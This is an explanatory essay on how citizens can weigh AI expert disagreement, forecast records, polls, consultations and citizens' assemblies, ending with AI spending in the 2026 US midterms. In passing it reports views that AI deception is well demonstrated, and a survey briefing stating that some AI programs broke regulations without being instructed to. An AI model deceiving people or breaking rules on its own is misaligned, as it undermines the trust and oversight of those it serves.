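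A novice can't check much of what an expert's argument rests on, but he can watch how experts answer each other. If one expert answers every objection and her rival keeps ignoring them, she probably knows more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts exchanged comments over several rounds, records some who say that AI has no goals of its own and others who think its ability to deceive has been well demonstrated. A voter can't settle whether AI has goals, but she can ask whether those who deny it can explain the deception, and whether those who fear deception can say how it would lead to a loss of control. She can also assess Shendruk's objection, since it takes no training to see that nobody has watched a hundred civilizations build advanced AI. But a lack of data doesn't make the risk small. Goldman warned, however, that polished speakers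 can seem better informed than they are, and anyone can now get a polished rebuttal from a chatbot.

People can count how many experts agree, but how much weight that number deserves depends on whether the experts reached their views separately. Many AI experts signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for making that risk "a global priority". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

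Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A novice who starts at even odds should become 67% confident after hearing her endorse it. If a second, equally reliable expert worked the question out separately and agrees, the novice's confidence should rise to 80%. If the second expert is the first one's pupil and merely repeats what she told him, it should stay at 67%, and a hundred more such pupils would make no difference. Goldman shows that even a pupil who only sometimes agrees with his teacher adds no support if he is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right.

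Many AI researchers trained in the same few laboratories and moved between the same few companies. Their beliefs also influence where they choose to work. Someone who finds runaway AI absurd is unlikely to join a team that tries to prevent it, so agreement within that team partly reflects who applied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. The typical person at a Harvard event on the subject put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 40–60%, while the median among 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%. The event's organizers asked a slightly different question, more than two years later, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

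Credentials help exclude people who know nothing about AI, but they don't settle this dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio fear losing control of it, and LeCun has long dismissed that fear. The award recognizes skill at building neural networks, which isn't the same as skill at foreseeing their effects. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete as a miss.

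Financial interest is easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, a financial interest can favor either reassuring or alarming claims. A company gains if customers think its product is safe, but it may also gain if investors think the product is nearly all-powerful, or if frightened legislators pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Hubinger's warning could therefore be an admission against his employer's interest or an advertisement. Safety groups also have a financial interest, because they depend on donors who fear catastrophe, and so do skeptical newsletters, which depend on subscribers who enjoy skepticism.

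A novice can ask what a speaker would lose by being believed. An employee with shares who calls for a binding slowdown is risking more than one who only says that the future is frightening. Agreement between people with different interests also deserves extra weight. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may expect such growth because they see unreleased models, because they profit from the expectation, or because people who expect it go to work there. An outsider can't easily tell which of these reasons applies, and a bias shared by the whole field would be even harder to spot. In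 the worst case, all the experts may have interests that differ from the novice's, and Guerrero suspects in *Living with Ignorance* that this is the usual case.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Hardly anyone can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Nobody has a record of predicting losses of control over advanced AI, but experts have made many predictions about AI's progress, and researchers have begun to score them.

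### How well people have predicted AI progress

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, made up of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in prediction contests). The institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares many forecasts, including his own and those in a survey of over 1,000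 published AI researchers.

| Who forecast, and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When will AI solve a famous open mathematics problem? | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| The 421, around the start of 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
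| The 421 | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| The 421 | Share of Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Panel, April–May 2026 | Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

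In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on all 38 questions combined, though the experts underestimated AI less. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. So for the next year or two, a retired teacher who continues the line on a chart may do as well as a typical specialist. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's.

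The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, less than a year after the report. Even a METR researcher who measures AI progress for a living found, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), that her January forecasts for software engineering looked "much too conservative" a month later.

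Some people did expect AI to advance faster than it has. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies came closest, though what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger counts only one of five prominent predictions as correct. One that it counts as wrong was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, a level Anthropic reported for its own code in September 2026. Only Todd gives credit for predictions that were nearly right, so the two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Progress has also been slower than in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI development. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

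Forecasters predicted AI's effects less accurately than its test scores. They underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, though Todd notes that most were right to expect little change in employment by now. A school board should probably plan for new AI abilities to arrive sooner than most experts expect, without assuming that they will transform work in the same year.

None of this shows who is right about losing control. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging experts from the outside doesn't reliably lead novices to better-justified beliefs, which seems right on this question. But a voter may not need a precise estimate of the risk. If she would want outside inspection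 of frontier models whether the risk is 5% or 50%, the experts' disagreement needn't change her vote. The disagreement matters more for drastic measures, such as a long halt to development, which she might support at 50% and oppose at 1%.

### How AIDS activists learned enough to change drug trials

In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes novices who became knowledgeable, whereas Goldman assumed that novices remain novices. In the late 1980s, AIDS killed nearly everyone who developed it, and doctors had one approved drug against the virus, AZT. Members of ACT UP, a protest group that began in New York in 1987, started studying how researchers tested new drugs. Iris Long, a chemist, taught them the basics. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter with no scientific training, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a glossary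 for the group.

The activists objected to trials that gave placebos to dying people, barred them from taking other medicines, and excluded many women and drug users. Patients were already getting around the rules by sharing pills or paying chemists to find out which ones were fake, so the activists could argue that the strict designs were cruel and also produced bad data. In October 1988 they besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration. By about 1990 they had seats on the committees of the federal trial network, researchers had loosened many of the entry rules, and officials had agreed to offer some experimental drugs to people who couldn't join a trial.

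Epstein says the activists gained credibility by learning the scientists' language, speaking for the patients whom researchers needed as volunteers, and tying moral arguments to arguments about method. It also helped that they took sides in an existing dispute, in which some statisticians had long wanted trials to resemble ordinary medical care. Many were well-educated white men with useful connections, and they were fighting for their own and their friends' lives.

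The activists also made mistakes. They had pressed for quick approvals based on blood counts rather than survival. In 1993 a large European trial found that giving AZT early raised the counts without helping people live longer. Some of them then began to ask for slower, larger trials.

Nurses are in a similar position with hospital software. They know how people really use it, and the hospital depends on their cooperation. A nurse who wants to influence the training of a frontier model has less leverage, because the company doesn't need volunteers from her ward and publishes little about what it does. The activists also took about three years, which is a long time to react in AI.

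### Relying on an intermediary or a chatbot

Most people won't spend three years studying such things. Early in her career, Siddarth wanted everyone to control their own data, but she told Naismith that within a month she realized nobody, including her, wanted to do the work. She wanted "a trustworthy intermediary" to look after her interests. For a nurse, this might be her union, and for a patient, a patients' association. Independent evaluators can play this role for tests of models, and members of a citizens' assembly can hear evidence that their neighbors don't have time to hear.

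A novice still has to choose an intermediary organization, which may come to depend on the companies it watches. But this choice is easier than judging a technical claim, because she can find out who funds the organization, whether it has ever published something its funders disliked, whether it corrects its errors, and whether its members can replace its leaders.

Asking an AI system is quicker. By July 2026, AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on an ongoing forecasting test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That makes them useful for short-term forecasts, but less so for disputes among experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the survey question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers.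 The models learned from much of the same text, so their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions. The companies that make them also have a stake in the answer.

If a chatbot tells a voter where to vote, she can confirm the answer with the election office in a minute. Its judgment of a safety evaluation is harder to check, so it is safer to ask it to explain terms or find the best objection to her own view.

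### A routine for two hours a month

Two hours a month is enough to follow one decision, such as a data center permit or a hospital's next software contract, but not AI as a whole.

1. **Ten minutes:** Write down what is being decided, who decides and by when. Mark which parts depend on facts and which on what people are willing to accept.
2. **Forty minutes:** Read one original document, such as the permit application or the contract, rather than news about it. A chatbot can explain the jargon, but check anything important in the document itself.
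3. **Thirty minutes:** Find a well-informed person on each side. Look up who pays them and what they predicted a year or two ago, and see whether they answer each other's main point.
4. **Ten minutes:** Write down a prediction with a date and a probability, and check an old one.
5. **Thirty minutes:** Talk to someone the decision will affect, or write to the person who will make it.

When a source gives a probability, it is worth finding out exactly what people were asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that changing a question's wording moved the median date in a survey of AI researchers by more than 69 years. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of a 23% figure for rapid AI progress. Panelists had predicted what share of their fellow panelists would later judge progress to be rapid, not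 how likely rapid progress was.

Five people with ten hours a month between them can divide the reading so that each learns one part of the subject properly, as the members of ACT UP did. In a month when the council votes, they should write the letter before doing the reading.

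## Finding out what the public wants from AI

A councillor who gets forty letters against a data center can't tell whether the town's other residents agree or have even heard of the plan. Governments and AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale, and they use three main methods to find out what the public wants. Pollsters ask a sample of people the same questions. In an open consultation, officials publish a plan and invite anyone to comment. In a citizens' assembly, organizers choose a group by lot to mirror the population and give its members time to study the question before answering.

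Polls, consultations and assemblies are poor substitutes for one another. Polls are good for counting opinions, consultations are good for collecting objections that officials hadn't thought of, and assemblies give some idea of what people would want if they had time to think.

### What surveys find

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% chose "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too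 fast".

Most Americans also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 people in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Of those surveyed, 68% said "too little" and 8% said "too much". Even among heavy users of AI, 63% said "too little".

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Support for human control was easy to express because respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for it. People were less sure who should act, and 39% trusted neither party on AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about self-driving trucks, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

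Polls elsewhere give a more mixed picture. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a poll, conducted by Opinium in April, in which seven in ten people in Britain worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Elena Simperl, who directs the college's AI institute, says the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better (quoted in Greenberg, *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). She may be right, but someone who worries about jobs could want AI development to be slower or to be done better.

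Ipsos (2026) polled about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025. Given a choice between advancing science through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through AI regulation, 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation. Google commissioned the poll, and the question described regulation as a way to protect industries, which sounds less appealing than protecting patients or children.

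Some people have mixed feelings about AI. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that, on average across 32 countries, 52% of people under 35 are nervous about AI and 56% are excited about it. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so the two groups must overlap. A pollster can get more hopeful or more fearful answers from people who feel both by choosing what to ask.

### How the question changes the answer

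The clearest example is a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter rules. Respondents had to choose between two policies at a time.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | A ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
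| A temporary ban | No rules | 63% | 17% |

Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite a different figure, since 63% of voters would choose a ban in one question and 21% in the other. The word "temporary" may explain some of the gap, but the answers don't contradict each other. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least will choose a ban over no rules but reject it in favor of standards. Either figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the alternative was.

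Giving people arguments seems to matter less. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov divided Americans into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among those who heard no arguments, 61% among those who heard arguments for a pause, and 60% among those who heard both sides. The largest difference, 3 points, is much smaller than the 42-point gap between the two figures for a ban.

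Poll results may also depend on how easily people can say they don't know. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had regulated AI enough. In a national survey cited by Stanford HAI, 41% thought federal regulation wouldn't go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, which leaves about a third who chose neither. The second question was about the future, so more people could reasonably be unsure. But the pollsters may also have handled "not sure" differently, so that one survey recorded vague feelings as firm opinions and the other didn't.

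Some pollsters mention a possible downside when they ask people whether they want AI rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,741 registered voters. Voters generally still preferred rules when told that the United States might lose its lead. Their answers are better evidence of what they want than answers to a question about whether safety is important, though few of them can have known how large that lead was.

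Other surveys brief people before asking for their views. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) begins its AI questionnaire by telling respondents, for example, that some AI programs have broken regulations without being instructed to. This makes the answers better informed but less typical, since most voters never read such a briefing. The people who write the briefing also gain some influence over the result.

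People can also want regulation without caring much about it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found for Gallup that American voters' top concerns before the November 2026 midterms were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) also found the economy first in a Pew survey. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AP-NORC found AI well behind the economy and living costs. Politicians should remember that most of the 68% who want more regulation would vote on something else. EconoTimes also cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community, so people may feel more strongly about things nearby.

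Polls therefore show the direction of public opinion but few of the details. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, makes the same complaint about polls on which rules Americans want and who should make them. A legislator can't learn from a poll whether people would still want a test for frontier models if it delayed a useful medicine by six months, unless pollsters ask exactly that and respondents have some idea of what the test does.

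### What happens to comments in a consultation

An open consultation lets people raise points that no pollster thought to ask about. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations and found that few people took part and that officials made little visible use of what participants wrote.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with openly published weights | A national AI roadmap | Responsible AI |
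| Open for comment | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published responses |
| What officials did | Issued a report that didn't show how comments had affected it | Published the final roadmap six days later, with the same structure | Published a response that linked concerns to planned actions |

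Roughly one person in a million responded in the United States and Colombia, and about 20 in a million in Australia. The American figure for individuals may overstate how many ordinary people took part, because some individuals may be experts. Aaronson and Moreno think the comments came mostly from insiders with a stake in whether companies publish their models' weights. The US government had announced the consultation mainly in speeches at Washington research institutes and in its official gazette. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

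Colombia's ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, so at least one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry told Moreno that its staff had analyzed the comments carefully and put the relevant ones into the final document. Aaronson and Moreno found no marked changes to confirm this. The staff could have read the 73 comments in six days, but that was hardly enough time to rethink a national plan.

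Australia did better, with 549 participants at roundtables and an online town hall in addition to the written submissions. During the consultation, an inquiry published its findings on Robodebt, an automated system that had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients, so Australians had a recent reason to care. In reply to the comments, the government set up a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards for AI. Aaronson and Moreno still decline to call Australia responsive, because they don't think the comments led any of the three governments to change policy. That seems a little harsh, since the Australian government named and answered particular submissions.

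The low number of responses matters less than it seems to, because a consultation can't measure public opinion however many people respond. Respondents choose themselves, and a company can easily organize a thousand identical letters. One nurse's explanation of why a proposed rule would fail on a night shift may be more useful than all those letters. But if officials don't reply, she can't tell whether anyone read her comment, and she has little reason to write another. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey of rich countries in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt the views expressed in a consultation.

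### How a citizens' assembly works

Organizers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery. They invite thousands of people at random, then draw again among those who accept, so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. This prevents the people with the most at stake from making up most of the group, as they tend to in a consultation. The lottery can't fully correct for some kinds of people being more willing than others to accept, so organizers usually pay members and help with childcare.

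The members then hear evidence from specialists and from people the issue affects, which gives them common facts to argue about. Whoever picks the speakers has a lot of influence. A group that hears about the risk of losing control of AI only from Geoffrey Hinton will probably leave more worried than one that hears only from Yann LeCun. Careful organizers have people with opposing views agree on the list of speakers and let members request others.

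Members then deliberate, usually in small groups with a facilitator who keeps confident members from doing all the talking. They meet so that members can hear the reasons behind views they don't share and perhaps change their minds, though they may still disagree. In *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), 28 Montréal residents rated pictures of streets for qualities such as accessibility and inclusivity. Discussion brought their ratings closer on some qualities but left disagreements on others. When members vote on their recommendations, organizers should publish the counts so that officials can see how much disagreement remains.

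The last step is the official reply. A government that commissions an assembly should promise beforehand to answer every recommendation by a set date and to give reasons for any it rejects. Ireland's 99-member assembly on abortion recommended a more liberal law in 2017. Parliament took up the question, and a year later two thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. In France, President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of the climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

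Assemblies are also expensive. Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 a member. That is a small sum to spend on a national decision about frontier AI, but far too much for one hospital's software contract.

The UK's People's Panel on AI was far smaller. In November 2023, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 people chosen by lot. They attended a public conference alongside the summit, questioned specialists and wrote seven recommendations, including one for a continuing citizens' panel. A random sample of 11 has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the panel can't represent national opinion, but it can show that non-experts are able to produce reasonable proposals within a week. The government hadn't commissioned the panel, so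 it had no obligation to reply to the members.

Taiwan's digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, ran an assembly with a much clearer result. Fraudsters were using AI to put celebrities' faces in investment advertisements. In March 2024 the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and 447 people met online for a day in groups of about ten. By Tang's account, more than 85% of them supported measures such as making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. The legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties in July, four months later, which is very fast for a law. But the government already wanted to stop the scams, so the assembly probably affected how the law works more than whether it passed.

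A deliberative poll measures how opinions change by having participants answer the same questions before and after discussing a subject. Stanford University ran one with Meta, the owner of Facebook, in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants generally became more positive about AI, and most would accept chatbots that act like people or draw on past conversations, if users know about it. Meta learned which features would annoy people, but it chose the subject and kept the power to decide what to do, and the questions did not cover whether it should build more powerful models.

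### Public input into how a model behaves

Anthropic went further in 2023 and let the public write some of the principles for a model. The company trains its models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that it usually wrote itself. During training, an AI system compares possible answers and favors the ones that fit the principles better, so changing the list can change the model's behavior.

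For the experiment, Anthropic worked with Siddarth's Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region, but left out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people by how they vote, which produced two groups here. The researchers kept the statements that both groups supported, merged the duplicates and reworded the rest as principles.

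The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. It put more weight on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, which included age, religion and disability. The two models' political opinions were about the same.

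So public input can change a model without making it less capable, at least for a small model in 2023. But by keeping only what both groups liked, the researchers left out most of the questions on which Americans disagree, which are the questions that most need a fair procedure. They also made many small choices about merging and rewording, which could have affected the result as much as some of the votes did.

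The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a much longer document, which its staff wrote after getting comments from outside specialists.

In 2023, OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025, it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to judge sample answers, and had compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI sometimes changed the document and sometimes declined to, as with political content tailored to particular users. The participants influenced the document's wording, but OpenAI decided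 which suggestions to accept.

Outside the large companies, Mushkani spent two years working with 30 community organizations in Montréal to collect 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces, then used them to retrain an image-making model. In 2,100 judgments of the results, residents preferred the retrained model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Mushkani treats the large neutral share as a sign that the city should discuss the question further rather than let engineers force an answer, though some residents may not have seen much difference.

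All these projects concern how a finished model should behave. Participants had no say over how capable the next model should be or how soon a company should train it.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang want to give ordinary people a say on that. They published their proposal eleven days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September 2026 for slower improvement in AI models. Amodei promised to give independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang welcome this but think it isn't enough, because the companies would still engage the evaluators and define the danger levels they test against. That gives a rival company little reason to trust the result, and a rival government even less. They propose adding a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity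 and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

The idea's main strength is that everyone has an equal chance of a seat, including people in countries with no frontier AI companies. No existing government could easily play the same role. In 25-country surveys cited by Stanford HAI, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China. The European Union did best, at 53%, but it isn't neutral either.

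Equal chances would also make the assembly hard to accept for the countries that matter most. If 100 seats followed population, China would have about 17 and the United States about four. American politicians would surely cite this gap after any vote they disliked. China's government would have to allow an honest lottery on its territory and let the people chosen speak freely. Organizers could give the two countries equal numbers of seats, but that would make the assembly more like a negotiation than a representative sample of humanity.

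The assembly would also have to be quick. The nearest precedent is the Global Assembly on climate, which had 100 members from around the world and met online for about eleven weeks in late 2021. Its organizers spent far longer preparing. An assembly that met separately for each new model would always be late. A permanent body with rotating members could instead decide in advance what evidence would justify the next step, such as a certain result in a test for deception, and leave inspectors to check whether a company had met the condition. The members wouldn't need to understand every model, and their decision could last through several releases.

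Nobody would have to obey the proposed assembly. The climate assembly presented its declaration at a United Nations summit, but no government was bound to act on it. Landemore and Tang reply that if the race is a stag hunt, mutual trust is enough and coercion isn't necessary. But most of that trust would come from the inspectors, because they can see what a rival is doing and the assembly can't. The assembly could help governments agree on a pace. Two governments that both want to slow down may still disagree about how much, and each will suspect the other's figure of being self-serving, so they might find the assembly's figure easier to accept. The assembly probably won't change the mind of a government that would rather race whatever the other does.

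The Citizens' Track on AI is already campaigning for international talks on AI to include community assemblies and global deliberation among citizens. It asks governments for much less than Landemore and Tang do, since diplomats could listen to the assemblies and then ignore them. The campaign launched a white paper around events in Geneva in July 2026, and later that month published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on governing AI. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local groups that want to hold their own assemblies. Its supporters include Connected by Data, its interim secretariat, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group. Some supporters organize assemblies themselves, so they have an interest in seeing more of them.

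### Telling real influence from a show of consultation

People who study participation have complained for decades that institutions ask for the public's views without giving up any power. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why this continues even where officials mean well. Agencies prove they consulted people by keeping records, such as attendance counts and lists of concerns, and they choose the headings before anyone speaks. These headings can accommodate a worry about data security but usually not the objection "Don't build this at all", which disappears or becomes one preference among many. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap and looked for it in 22 documents about three American systems.

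In 2016, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county says it held six community meetings about the project. Its records list staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as participants, but no families whose data the software uses. Other researchers had found families who objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger, but Pandey and Saxena couldn't find that objection in the official record.

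Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. Residents later spoke at several council hearings, and the council extended the contract in 2020 anyway. One of the organizers, Tawana Petty, said she was "beyond exhausted". In 2021 the city passed an ordinance that requires a hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, except in what the police judge to be an emergency.

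An ordinance in Oakland, California, requires the city council to consider a privacy commission's advice and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before approving surveillance technology. The police must also report every year on how they use it. Even with these rules, the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had asked for.

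Three American cases can't show that these rules produce better decisions. Pandey and Saxena also write as if an institution that hears an objection and goes ahead has failed to listen, which isn't always true. Detroit's council had to consider crime victims as well as the people under surveillance, and it could have listened to both and still voted to keep the cameras. The opponents could fairly demand an answer to their argument that the technology was biased against Black residents. Even Oakland's commission only advises, and elected councillors decide.

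Still, Pandey and Saxena's comparison and Aaronson and Moreno's study suggest several things to look for when a government or company asks for the public's views on AI.

- **Can the answer be no?** If the agency has already signed the contract, as Detroit's police had, people are probably discussing details.
- **Who took part?** A long list of organizations may not include anyone whom the system will affect.
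- **Who has to make the case?** In Oakland the city must find that a technology is worth its costs, so residents don't have to prove that it is harmful.
- **Who is in charge of the process?** A separate body with its own budget and a legal right to documents is harder to ignore than an advisory board inside the agency.
- **What changed?** Officials should be able to point to differences between the draft and the final version, and to give reasons for rejecting the main objections.
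- **Will anyone look again?** A yearly review lets people object to harms that nobody foresaw at the first hearing.

Few consultations will do well on all six. A company asking users about its chatbot's tone may not need to, because the stakes are low and the tone is easy to change. A town deciding on a data center should do much better. The councillor can start by getting the hearing scheduled before the council agrees to anything, and by asking that the notice list refusal as an option.

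## Acting through elections, laws and local permits

Even if every resident at the hearing says no, the council can still vote yes. The best-known recent study of whether governments generally do what the public wants is discouraging. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 poll questions put to Americans between 1981 and 2002, each about a possible change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared these outcomes with what middle-income people, people near the top tenth of incomes and large interest groups wanted. Once they allowed for the wishes of the rich and the interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. A change happened about 18% of the time when one in five rich people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

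Other researchers think this is too gloomy. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine questions in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's method could miss influence that middle-income people did have. The critics are probably right that ordinary Americans lose less often than the original study suggests. But if they often win only because richer people agree with them, that won't help them when richer people disagree.

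Neither side disputes that policy is hard to change. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that 80% of the public supported happened less than half the time. So the 68% of Americans who want more AI regulation can't count on getting it just because they are a majority.

Paul Burstein also concluded, in a 2003 review of the research, that public opinion affects policy more on issues that people consider important. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper explains why. When few voters follow an issue, legislators depend on lobbyists for information and lose nothing by siding with them, but when many voters follow it, a legislator who sides with business can lose her seat. More voters will follow a plan for a data center beside a school than the legal definition of an AI safety incident, so if Culpepper is right, residents should have more influence over the data center.

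### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI was a significant issue for the first time. Groups on several sides spent heavily, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million coming from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules or less power for AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

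| Groups | Main donors | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding rules for frontier AI companies | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
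| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

In the general election, the competitive race where Leading the Future spent the most was the South Carolina Senate race. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

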